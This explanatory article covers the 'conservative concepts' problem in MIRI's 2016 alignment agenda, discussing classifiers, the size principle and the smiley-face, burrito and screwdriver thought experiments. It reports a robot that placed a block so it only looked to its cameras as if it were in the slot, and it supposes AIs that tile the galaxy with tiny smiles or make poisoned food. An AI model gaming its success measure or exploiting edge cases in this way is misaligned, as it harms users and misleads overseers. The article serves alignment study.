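# The conservative concepts problem in early AI alignment agendas

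## Background: giving an AI system a task by showing it examples

The conservative concepts problem is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. It arises when a user shows an AI system some examples of a thing, such as sandwiches, and asks it to make another. The user wants an ordinary sandwich, but the system may have learned a rule that many strange objects also satisfy. In 2015 and 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organization in Berkeley, California, asked how to make such a system produce the ordinary one. They had in mind future systems far more capable than those of the time, but the difficulty already appears with classifiers, a common machine-learning tool.

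### Labelling objects and making them

A classifier is a program that sorts objects by whether they belong to a category, such as sandwiches. Instead of writing down a definition of the category, its builders collect positive examples (sandwiches) and negative examples (other things), and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels on nearly all of them. The result is a function f that takes a description of an object x, such as a photograph or a 3D scan, and returns a number f(x) between 0 and 1, which people usually read as the probability that x is a sandwich.

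Normally, someone uses a classifier f to identify an object x they already have, by computing f(x). But a system can also use f to choose what to make, by searching through everything it could make and making the x for which f(x) is largest. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the research agenda MIRI published in 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this the naive approach to producing things from examples.

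Errors in f matter much more when a system searches for the object with the highest score than when it classifies objects it is given. Suppose f wrongly gives a high score to one object in a million. A person who shows it a thousand objects has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a mistake. A system that searches a billion candidates of the same kind will find roughly a thousand mistakes, and if one of them scores higher than every real sandwich, the system will make that one. Taylor and colleagues attribute the problem to the negative examples. A classifier works well when the negatives in its training set resemble those it will later face, but a search for the highest score leads to strange near-misses, which training sets often represent badly.

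An edge case, in this literature, is an instance that formally satisfies a goal but is extreme or odd in ways the goal-giver did not intend. In a 2016 talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, gave the examples of a very small sandwich, a very large one and a toxic one. All of these are arguably sandwiches, so a classifier that accepts them has not misclassified them. Taylor also described a plain error by an existing system. A classifier correctly labelled a picture as a panda with 57% confidence, but after Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy made a tiny change to the picture, it answered "gibbon" with 99% confidence. A system that makes things to fit a learned concept runs into both edge cases and classification errors, and better accuracy would fix only the errors.

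Paul Christiano, a researcher whose ideas fed into the MIRI agenda, described a robotics experiment in a comment on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a list of research problems on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. The roboticist Chelsea Finn had told him about the experiment, in which, as he recalled, the task was to put a block into a slot. The researchers demonstrated the task, trained a robot to recognize success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognize as success. The robot placed the block far from the slot, but in a position where it looked to the robot's cameras as if it were in the slot. Christiano thought the researchers had then fixed the problem by adding data on the robot's joint positions. He acknowledged that the example does not illustrate the full difficulty.

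In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study how small an error in a target can be and still do harm. They consider a simplified world with a finite number N of possible states, where people and the AI agent each assign every state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the two sets of values disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose people do not value all states equally and rate none of them a perfect 1. Then the agent can have values that meet this guarantee and still lead a strong enough optimizer to the worst possible state exactly when β ≥ 1/N, so disagreement on a single state is enough.

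Their illustration is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People give 0.9 to the setting that lets both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings that make one train turn, and 0 to the setting that makes both turn and crash. An agent whose values match on the first three settings but give the crash 1.0 agrees with people on three settings out of four, yet it will choose the crash. The theorem shows that such values can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce them. For an agent that picks the option it values most, an error is dangerous when it ranks a bad option first. An agent that mistakenly gave the crash 0.5 would be wrong about the same setting but do no damage, because it would still choose the setting valued at 0.9.

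### Why the best-scoring option tends to be extreme

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a general reason to expect bad options there in the online discussion that followed Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) in November 2014. He observed that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

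For example, suppose a system plans the day in a canteen kitchen whose staff have ten hours of working time. Let x be the hours they spend cooking and y the hours they spend cleaning, so that x + y ≤ 10 and neither is negative. An hour of cooking yields 40 meals, and the manager has told the system to maximize the number of meals, so the objective is 40x. Here n is 2 and k is 1, since y does not appear in the objective. The manager had in mind something like eight hours of cooking and two of cleaning, which gives 320 meals. But each hour moved from cleaning to cooking adds 40 to the score and subtracts nothing, so the highest-scoring plan is x = 10 and y = 0, which gives 400 meals and leaves no time for cleaning.

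The possible plans form a triangle, and the best one sits at a corner. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, a web supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, connects Russell's remark to the fundamental theorem of linear programming, by which a linear objective over a convex polygon reaches its maximum at a corner. It also claims that many practical problems are similar enough for a similar result to hold, which is a rule of thumb. The canteen example also shows why Russell wrote "often". Cleaning falls to zero because it competes with cooking for the same ten hours. If cleaning took no time, every value of y would give the same score, so maximising the score would not require zero cleaning. Leaving a variable out of the objective does harm when that variable uses up a resource needed to increase the objective, and most things people care about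 use up time, money or material.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the observation into a theorem. In their model, human utility depends on several attributes of the world that draw on limited resources, and a robot optimizes a proxy that covers only some of those attributes. Under certain conditions, the robot can push human utility arbitrarily low. The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that the theorem covers too narrow a class of proxies, because a proxy could respond to every attribute and just be simpler than the real utility function. Cross and colleagues responded to the objection by finding a condition under which such proxies can also be catastrophic.

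The canteen manager could try to fix this by requiring at least two hours of cleaning. The system then schedules exactly two hours and sacrifices something else the manager forgot to specify, perhaps the freshness of the ingredients. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* sets out a general hypothesis, held by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if designers forbid one extreme solution, the new highest-scoring option is likely to be extreme in another way, and that most simple patches will fail like this. How extreme the solution is depends on optimization pressure, meaning how widely and how hard a system searches for the option that scores highest. A manager who compares three rotas by hand may never consider one without any cleaning, but a program that checks every possible rota will find it.

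A goal learned from examples can have the same problem. Training makes f depend on features that distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones. If no object in the training set is toxic, toxicity can't help distinguish them, so f may not depend on it. Toxicity is then one of Russell's remaining variables, and a system that looks for the cheapest object with a high score could choose a poisonous ingredient.

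### Task-directed AI

MIRI's researchers cared about such cases because of the kind of AI they hoped somebody would build first. Yudkowsky (2016) described it as a system that people could safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. He phrased the request as "Just paint all cars pink", and the difficulty is getting the system to do only that. It should not fill the universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything in sight to make sure it covers anything that might count as a car. Nor should it use cheaper white paint under pink light, or build self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car is done. The tiny cars and the white paint are edge cases of what was requested, but the self-replicating machines would be a bad way to paint even ordinary cars.

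A system of this kind is a task-directed AI, meaning an advanced AI system whose users give it limited tasks, as opposed to one that pursues open-ended goals of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called the first a "genie" and the second a "sovereign". In the 2016 talk, Taylor gave building a million houses and curing cancer as examples of tasks. Her example of a goal too abstract to count as a task was learning human values and doing what people would consider good after enough reflection.

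Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the reasons for thinking that a task-directed system might be easier to make safe. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system whose abilities are as broad as a person's.)

- The system can put questions to its users before and during a task, provided that it recognizes an unclear situation as unclear.
- A task ends. The system can complete it in a limited region of space and time with a limited amount of effort.
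- The system needs only enough power for its task, so its designers can limit its abilities.
- Describing one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, may be simpler than describing everything that people value.

The same page describes the gain modestly, as a possible change from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback it mentions is that whoever controls a task-directed system decides what it does for as long as it runs, and so faces a continuing temptation to misuse it. Taylor hoped that such systems could avert the immediate catastrophic risks, and that people could then build more ambitious ones under less time pressure.

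The last of the four reasons depends most on learned concepts. Users can ask for pink cars without explaining all of human morality, but the system must have a usable idea of a car.

### The research agendas of 2014 to 2016

MIRI presented its first technical agenda in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the agenda, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) posed three challenges: to build agents that reliably pursue the goals they have, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to make agents that cooperate while their programmers correct the inevitable mistakes. Yudkowsky posted his list of open subproblems on Arbital on 15 March 2016, with conservatism as its first entry. On 4 May MIRI (2016) announced a new programme on task-directed AI and assigned it half the research team: Taylor,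 Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. In June a group that included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which focused on safety problems that researchers could study experimentally in the machine-learning systems of the day. MIRI released the 2016 agenda on 27 July.

The 2014 agenda took no position on how advanced AI would work. The 2016 agenda assumed that it would resemble the machine learning of the time, only much more powerful. Taylor also assumed that AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades and that building a task-directed version was a good idea, though she was not confident of all three assumptions. She and her co-authors set a high bar for solutions, which had to keep working in systems far more capable than any then in existence. They had in mind guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after some initial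 period. Their eight topics were these:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to notice, and report, that its training data do not settle how to classify a new case.
2. Robust human imitation: training a system to imitate people at complex and difficult tasks.
3. Informed oversight: training a system to act in ways that help a human overseer judge its work.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: giving a system goals about the world itself instead of its own sensor readings.
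5. Conservative concepts: training a classifier to form useful concepts that exclude very untypical examples and edge cases.
6. Impact measures: penalizing side effects, so that a system reaches its goal while disturbing little else.
7. Mild optimization: designing systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

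The topic most closely related to conservative concepts is inductive ambiguity, in which several plausible concepts fit the training data but disagree about a new case. If every training picture with a tank is cloudy and every picture without one is sunny, then "tank" and "cloudy day" fit the data equally well but classify a tank in the sun differently. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the agenda, used a cooking robot to contrast the two topics. The robot finds the fridge nearly empty, and there is a cat in the house. A system built to identify ambiguity would notice that it cannot tell whether cats are food, and ask. A system with a conservative concept of food would assume that they are not, because a cook does less harm by recognizing too few foods than too many. MIRI added that it was unclear how to formalize this kind of reasoning.

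Taylor and colleagues organized the agenda around two approaches, named after terms in the 2014 agenda. Value specification means making it easier to state the intended goal as an objective function. Error tolerance means designing systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the objective function is somewhat wrong. They acknowledged that the line between the two is blurry, and conservative concepts could belong to either, since a concept of "car" is part of the statement of the goal. MIRI's announcement listed the topic under error tolerance, and its chart of the three agendas showed no equivalent in the other two. The placement makes sense if one expects the learned concept to be wrong somewhere and wants its mistakes to be safe ones. In their conclusion, Taylor and her co-authors also grouped conservative concepts with impact measures and mild optimization, as work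 that would help designers build highly advanced systems that "fail gracefully" and that people can test and modify while they run.

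## What counts as a conservative concept

The 2016 agenda's one-line description of conservative concepts gives no way to check whether a concept qualifies. Yudkowsky had come closer to a definition on Arbital, where *Conservative concept boundary* describes the problem as drawing a simple boundary that contains the positive examples and as little else as possible. Simplicity and narrowness conflict because the simplest rule often accepts many things, and narrowing it often makes it longer.

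### Four rules that fit the same answers

Yudkowsky illustrated the definition with a guessing game. A person has a category of numbers in mind, and the learner asks whether particular numbers belong to it. The person answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. Yudkowsky listed four rules that agree with all seven answers. The table shows how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 each rule accepts, and how many of those the learner has not asked about.

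| Rule | Numbers accepted, from 1 to 100 | New numbers among them |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 46 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0 |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest of the four. It accepts 97, and without the limits of 1 and 100 it would also accept −1 and 9 to the power 999. Arbital compares such numbers to the strange objects that satisfy a learned goal, since they share one property with the examples but differ in other ways. The exact list accepts the fewest numbers, but Yudkowsky did not count it as simple, and a learner using it can't name another member of the category. Yudkowsky called "odd numbers from 3 to 19" both simple and conservative, and "primes from 3 to 19" slightly more complicated and even more conservative.

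No rule in the table is both the simplest and the one that accepts the fewest things, so the definition does not pick one. A learner that took "as few as possible" literally would choose the exact list, and only the word "simple" rules this out. In a talk quoted in *Open-Category Classification*, a 2018 blog post about classifiers that can answer "I don't know", Yudkowsky added that the boundary should leave enough room around the examples for the AI to make a new one. This excludes the exact list but not "3, 5, 13, 19 and 97". The definition does not specify how to weigh simplicity against the number of things accepted, such as how much longer a rule may be if the extra length halves that number.

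Counting the instances of a concept is easy when they are numbers, because the learner receives the numbers themselves. A system that learns about sandwiches receives camera images, and a poisoned sandwich can produce the same image as a safe one. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the things that caused the images, as the system models them. "As few as possible" then refers to physical objects, and someone has to decide how to count them.

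### The size principle

Psychologists had studied almost the same question in people. Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999) describes an experiment in which eight people saw one or more numbers that a hidden computer program accepted, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32" also fit those examples. Tenenbaum loosely described the rules people preferred as the most specific ones that include all the examples and are also psychologically simple, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition.

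Tenenbaum explained the preference for specific rules with Bayesian probability, in which a learner weighs each rule by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the examples. Suppose a rule h accepts |h| numbers, and each example is drawn independently from them, with every number equally likely. The likelihood of the rule is then (1/|h|)ⁿ, the probability of drawing a particular sequence of n examples. Tenenbaum called the resulting preference for rules that accept fewer numbers the size principle.

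For the four positive examples in Yudkowsky's game, n is 4, and the likelihoods are:

- all odd numbers: (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000
- odd numbers from 3 to 19: (1/9)⁴, or 1 in 6,561
- primes from 3 to 19: (1/7)⁴, or 1 in 2,401
- only 3, 5, 13 and 19: (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256

If the category were all odd numbers up to 100, it would be an unlikely coincidence for four random draws to all be primes below 20. But the same reasoning favours the exact list of examples even more. Its likelihood is about 9 times that of the primes from 3 to 19 and about 24,000 times that of all odd numbers up to 100. No rule has a higher likelihood, because any rule that fits the examples must accept at least those four numbers.

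Tenenbaum avoided this result by leaving such lists out of the model. Its 5,083 rules were either familiar mathematical properties (odd, prime, multiple of ten) or unbroken intervals such as 16 to 23. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100, so the model excluded nearly all of them in advance. It included only one of Yudkowsky's four rules, "all odd numbers". Even with lists excluded, a version of the model that always chose the smallest rule that fit was "too conservative" when people had seen a single example, or several that fit no simple mathematical rule. This version matched people's ratings much less closely than the full model, which averages over rules (R² of 0.47 against 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). The size principle explains the preference for small rules, but the simplicity came from Tenenbaum's choice of which rules to include.

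A more general way to favour simplicity is to penalize every rule by the length of its description. Let L(h) be that length in bits, and let a rule's initial probability halve with each extra bit. The most probable rule is then the one with the smallest value of

L(h) + n × log₂|h|.

This formula supplies the missing trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the number of things the rule accepts. With n examples, halving that number justifies n extra bits of description. For the four examples, the second term is 22.6 bits for all odd numbers, 12.7 for the odd numbers from 3 to 19, 11.2 for the primes from 3 to 19 and 8.0 for the exact list. The primes from 3 to 19 therefore score better than the exact list only if their description is at least 3.2 bits shorter.

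In a comment on Arbital, Emma Borhanian questioned Yudkowsky's assumption that an exact list of the four numbers is more complex than the rule "all primes between 3 and 19". She thought a learner would need to see more numbers before it could import the definition of a prime and still count the rule as simple. A rough calculation supports her. Picking out one number from 1 to 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so the list of four takes 26.6 bits, while the endpoints 3 and 19 take 13.3. The primes rule is therefore shorter only if "prime" takes less than about 13 bits. Choosing one term from a vocabulary of about a thousand takes 10 bits, which is short enough, but only a learner that already has the concept can do this. A learner that has to spell out what a prime is would need far more. If the learner had seen all seven primes from 3 to 19, the list would take 46.5 bits, and "prime" could take up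 to 33. Which rule counts as simple therefore depends on the concepts the learner already has and the number of examples it has seen.

The length penalty can also push the learner too far towards broad rules. "All primes", which has no endpoints, fits the seven answers equally well and accepts 25 numbers. After four examples it scores about 6 bits better than "primes from 3 to 19", because stating the endpoints adds more bits than the smaller size saves. A learner that adopted the best-scoring rule would then accept 97. The narrower rule would score better only after eight examples, all between 3 and 19. Such a learner draws its widest boundaries when it has seen the least, which is bad in a system meant to be cautious. Its designers could give size more weight, but they would have to choose that weight themselves, because it would no longer follow from the probability calculation.

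### Taylor's two objections

Jessica Taylor considered this approach for physical objects in a 2015 post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. The learner would search for a simple set of good objects, assuming that its training examples are uniform random samples from that set. Taylor raised two objections and proposed a different measure.

The first was that the assumption about sampling is too strong. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how much a conclusion can depend on how the examples were chosen. A person learns that dogs and wolves both produce a substance called leptine, and wonders whether the producers are canines (36 species), placental mammals (4,000) or all mammals (5,000). Assume the three hypotheses start out equally likely. If a teacher picked the two animals at random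 from a list of leptine producers, which psychologists call strong sampling, getting two canines would be very unlikely under the broader hypotheses. The probability that only canines produce leptine therefore rises above 99%. Under weak sampling, somebody picks two animals at random, tests them and finds leptine in both. All three hypotheses predict those test results equally well, so each keeps a probability of one third.

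People seem to make the same distinction. Hayes and colleagues told some of their 184 participants that the examples had been chosen to illustrate a property, and others that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. The random-pages group rated broad generalizations at 5.23 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other group rated them at 4.33.

Yudkowsky's guessing game involves weak sampling, because the learner chooses which numbers to ask about. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 were not drawn from the category. Given the questions, each of the four rules predicts the seven answers with certainty, so every likelihood is 1 and a rule's size doesn't affect the calculation. Only the preference for simplicity remains, and it selects "all odd numbers". There is therefore no probabilistic reason to prefer the smaller rules in the example that introduced conservative concepts.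 Similarly, a user who shows a machine some sandwiches brings whatever is at hand, perhaps all from one bakery, so the sandwiches need not be a random sample of all acceptable ones.

Taylor's second objection was that the approach favours objects of low complexity. The atoms of a warm, irregular object such as an ordinary sandwich can be arranged in far more ways than those of a frozen, crystal-like one. The size principle penalises a rule according to how many arrangements it accepts, so a rule can include the crystalline objects with almost no added penalty.

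Suppose there are a million arrangements of ordinary sandwiches and ten of crystalline ones, which nobody wants to eat, and the learner has seen 1,000 sandwiches, all ordinary. A rule that also admits the crystalline ones accepts 1,000,010 arrangements, which lowers the likelihood of the examples by about 1%. If excluding the crystalline ones takes even one extra bit of description, the learner will admit them. Admitting another million irregular arrangements would instead halve the likelihood once for each example, a penalty of 1,000 bits, so the learner is much stricter about ordinary variation than about crystalline sandwiches.

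Taylor thought a different sampling assumption could remove this second fault. The learner could assume that its examples come from a universal prior restricted to the set of good objects. A universal prior gives more probability to objects that shorter programs can produce, so including simple objects would count more heavily against a proposed concept. But the learner would still be assuming that somebody drew the examples at random from the good set, and Taylor did not expect reasonable results.

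### The agenda's definition by exclusion

The 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues defines a conservative concept by two things it should not be, rather than by a formula of this kind. It should not be as simple as possible, because the simplest description of a category may admit many edge cases. It also should not be perfectly minimal. A system that has scanned 10,000 screwdrivers and accepts only those exact objects may report that it can't make any more, since it can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan. A conservative concept lies somewhere between these extremes and matches "our intuitions about conservatism".

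In the guessing game, this definition excludes "all odd numbers" and the exact list, and keeps the two rules that Yudkowsky liked. But it also keeps "all odd numbers except 7", which is neither the simplest rule nor the smallest and still accepts 97. The two exclusions are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the definition relies on intuition to rule out the remaining cases.

### Is it only a classifier that avoids false positives?

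In the discussion on Arbital, a commenter asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that stays simple while avoiding false positives, which are things it accepts but should have rejected. The comparison has some merit, since MIRI also wanted its cooking robot to recognize too few foods rather than too many. Similarly, an earlier wording of the problem, which Christiano quoted in a comment on Arbital, requires the learner to generate new cases that are almost certainly positive, but not to label every possible case correctly.

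Yudkowsky objected to the summary because every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description means little until somebody says how. He added that the usual methods might not be enough because the training data may be ambiguous in ways the users do not know about. The learner then lacks the information to work out what they meant, and it is safer to stay very close to the positive examples. The commenter answered that classifiers trade false positives against false negatives, and asked whether existing techniques that prioritize avoiding false positives would find a conservative boundary by default.

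A further comment turned the idea into a loss function, the quantity that a training procedure tries to make small:

loss = 100 × (1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (regularization).

Regularization here means a penalty on complexity, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets its importance. False positives count a hundred times as much as false negatives.

The guessing game is a hard case for this proposal. All four rules classify the seven numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero and only the complexity penalty is left. A learner that minimizes the loss will choose "all odd numbers", even if the factor of 100 becomes a million. The extra weight matters when the learner can't fit every training example and has to decide which errors to make. It doesn't affect how the learner classifies objects that are absent from the training data, which were the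 ones that worried Yudkowsky.

*Open-Category Classification* proposes a loss that does respond to them. Besides prediction errors and complexity, it penalizes the volume of the classifier's categories, meaning the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known category rather than "unknown". In the guessing game the shares are 50%, 9%, 7% and 4%, so the penalty separates the four rules. In effect, the loss treats every unlabelled object as a probable negative. This preserves the false-positive reading by changing what counts as a false positive. However, the exchange rate is again a problem. Images of cats are such a tiny share of all possible images that, according to the post, the raw proportion would disappear as a rounding error, and the post leaves open how to convert it into a useful penalty. A commenter suggested multiplying the volume by the prediction error,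 then noticed that a classifier could get a perfect score on that product by calling everything unknown.

The comment with the weighted loss also suggested that any real difference from ordinary classification would lie in detecting ambiguity and in "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, where the learner must either answer correctly or admit that it does not know. The agenda mentions a similar possibility, accepting only unambiguously positive instances. But a learner can detect ambiguity only between rules it is considering. Suppose it considers "all odd numbers" and "all primes". Both accept 97, so the learner finds no disagreement and treats 97 as safe, although it is five times as large as any example. A learner that stayed close to its examples would reject 97 even without a rule that excludes it. This is the best argument for treating conservatism as a separate requirement, but it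 depends on a measure of closeness that the definition does not provide.

### Whether conservative concepts are a natural kind

Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether conservative concepts are a natural kind. Philosophers use this term for a category that reflects a real division in the world, as gold does and "things worth packing for a picnic" does not. If conservative concepts are a natural kind, the rules that people would call conservative share some property that researchers could hope to find and write down. Otherwise, the name covers several different preferences, and a method that satisfies one may fail another.

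The psychological evidence on human intuitions is mixed. Tenenbaum's participants agreed closely about the powers of two, which suggests that people share a sense of the right narrow rule when the examples point to a familiar one. But the size principle may explain less of this agreement than Tenenbaum thought. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared several Bayesian models with a larger collection of human answers in the number game, covering 255 sets of examples. They scored the difference between each model and people from 0 (identical) to 1. Their standard model, which uses the size principle, scored 0.36, and a version that ignored the size of a rule scored slightly better, at 0.33.

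They also gave the game to o1-mini, an older OpenAI language model. A statistical model that used only likelihood, ignoring prior plausibility, fitted o1-mini's answers best. After a single example, o1-mini rarely accepted any number except the one it had seen. This is close to the minimal concept that the agenda warned against, and people given the same example respond differently. What an AI system treats as conservative may therefore differ from what its users would.

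Taylor and colleagues thought researchers could start working on methods before settling what counts as a conservative concept. They suggested that much of this work could aim to clarify what makes a good one.

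## The examples: smiling faces, burritos and screwdrivers

MIRI's researchers had no formula for conservative concepts, so they used examples to explain the idea. In each example, the instances a system has seen leave some feature unconstrained. The oldest example came from an argument that began more than ten years before the 2016 agenda.

### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make intelligent machines care about people. He rejected controlling them with laws, because laws are always ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Instead, people would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned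 into more intelligent ones as basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard himself foresaw a bad edge case, in which a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since each death would raise the average.

Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a drug would satisfy the proposal's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that a truly intelligent machine would form a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He compared this to his own pleasure at hearing happiness in his wife's voice, which had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with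 a doll and a tape recording.

The mannequins became smiley faces in a book chapter that Yudkowsky circulated as a draft in 2006. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2008) used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a superintelligence that took its values from the network might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a critical essay, calls this scenario "the Smiley Tiling Berserker".

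The system in this thought experiment has seen faces with and without smiles. The simplest rule that separates them might mention only the shape of the mouth and eyes. It would not restrict size or material, or require a living person, because the faces without smiles were also human and life-sized. If the goal is to have as many smiles as possible, the best smile is the smallest one that satisfies the rule. If a molecular face took a million carbon atoms, 70 kilograms of carbon, about the mass of one adult, would be enough for roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ faces.

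Such a system would seem to work at first. In a short version of the story for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky described an AI that begins by making existing people smile, so the method appears to pass its tests. The AI turns to molecular faces once it has invented the technology to build them. Yudkowsky (2006) had explained on the mailing list that training would not prevent this, because a young system can't make molecular faces and so nobody ever gets to label one "not a smile".

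Hibbard thought the scenario absurd. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he replied that people who could build a superintelligence could also build face recognition better than a human's, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory, because the AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. He added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

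Yudkowsky answered that more computing power would not help. In the story of the tank classifier that learned to recognize the weather, a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake. A system may detect every difference between a molecular face and a human one, but it must still learn whether those differences matter for the word "smile". People say a child in a photograph is smiling, although the photograph is only paper. Hibbard was right that a network can learn to reject tiny faces, but only if its trainers think to include them among the negative examples. The smiley faces do oversimplify his proposal, because he also relied on voices and body language, which a picture lacks. The mannequins were a better objection, since a mechanical figure can speak and move.

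On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested that a conservative concept might admit only the smiles of actual humans who are experiencing pleasure. Every smile in the training set belonged to a living person, so a narrow rule would require a living person even though no negative example made that necessary. The pleasure condition is less certain, because photo collections contain many posed smiles. A learner would include it only if the people in the examples were really enjoying themselves and the learner could represent this.

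### Burritos

Arbital's burrito problem is to get an AI system to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The user shows the system five burritos and five other things. The system must make a sixth burrito that isn't an exact copy of any of the first five. The simplest rule might accept anything that looks roughly right and consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Botulinum toxin is a protein made mostly of those four elements, so the rule would accept a burrito that contained it.

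The example does not include a reason why a system would end up with a poisonous burrito, but cost is a plausible one. The bacteria that produce botulinum toxin can grow in badly canned food. If badly canned beans cost less, a system looking for the cheapest burrito that fits the rule will use them.

Labeling poisoned burritos as negative examples is an obvious remedy, but each example may exclude only one danger, and the user has to think of all of them. If the user shows the system a burrito with botulinum toxin in it, the simplest correction to the rule would be to add "and no botulinum toxin", which would still allow ricin, a different toxic protein. If the user then adds a negative example with ricin, the rule may still allow iodine-131, which is radioactive. Iodine-131 behaves chemically like the ordinary iodine in table salt, so even a rule against every chemical poison could miss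 it.

A narrow boundary around the positive examples can exclude all three poisons. None of the five burritos contained botulinum toxin, ricin or iodine-131, so the rule "only substances found in the examples, in similar amounts" would keep them out, along with poisons nobody had thought of. The rule is also short, so it is simple as well as narrow. Yudkowsky hoped conservatism would replace some of the work of listing dangers with showing the system good examples that happen to be free of them.

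However, if none of the five burritos contained avocado, the same rule would exclude avocado as well as ricin, because the examples do not show which missing substances are harmful. Real food also contains thousands of compounds in varying amounts, so a sixth burrito will almost certainly contain traces of something the first five lacked, and a strict version of the rule would reject it.

Measuring overall similarity instead would be too lenient. Well under a milligram of botulinum toxin can kill an adult, so a deadly 300-gram burrito may be more than 99.999% identical by weight to a safe one. Someone therefore has to decide which small differences should count as large, and that requires some of the knowledge about poisons that the narrow boundary was supposed to make unnecessary.

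### Screwdrivers and sandwiches

The 2016 agenda's example uses far more data. Taylor and colleagues imagined showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. They worried it would make an extremely small one, because small screwdrivers may be cheaper and easier to produce.

Suppose the other objects are things like spoons, pens and keys, which are about the same size as screwdrivers. The simplest rule for identifying screwdrivers may then ignore size. Shrinking a 20-centimetre screwdriver to 2 millimetres divides each dimension by 100 and the amount of material by a million, so a system that minimizes cost would keep shrinking the tool until it became too hard to make. Adding 10,000 more ordinary objects of each kind would not change this, since none of them would be a tiny screwdriver with a negative label.

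A conservative concept would exclude screwdrivers far outside the size range of the examples. But if the examples were between 5 and 40 centimetres long, a system that minimizes cost would still choose 5 centimetres, because it would look for the cheapest screwdriver the concept allows. Taylor and colleagues had hoped for a "pretty average" screwdriver, but they can't have meant a literal average, because a blade halfway between flat and cross-shaped would fit neither kind of screw.

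In a talk that MIRI published on 28 February 2017, Taylor gave the examples of very small, very large and toxic sandwiches. A conservative concept would avoid these by making a system reluctant to accept anything near the edges of the range it searches. Taylor acknowledged that such a system might reject some good sandwiches, but she considered this less risky than accepting a toxic one.

The mistake also does little harm when a system is making things. If there are a million good sandwiches it could make and its concept rejects 99% of them, 10,000 remain, and it needs only one. A canteen that used the same concept to sort its stock would throw nearly everything away. The mistake is more serious when a task requires something new. For instance, a drug that cures cancer might be unlike any drug in the training set, and a system whose concept excluded such a drug might be unable to complete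 the task.

### Concepts about objects, not images

The agenda simplified the screwdriver example by assuming that the system receives detailed 3D scans. A scan may capture a screwdriver's shape without showing whether the blade is steel or wax. A camera captures even less. A poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one, so a narrower rule about images would only force the system to produce a more typical picture. The robot that made its block only appear to be in the slot had the same problem, because its measure of success depended on what its cameras showed.

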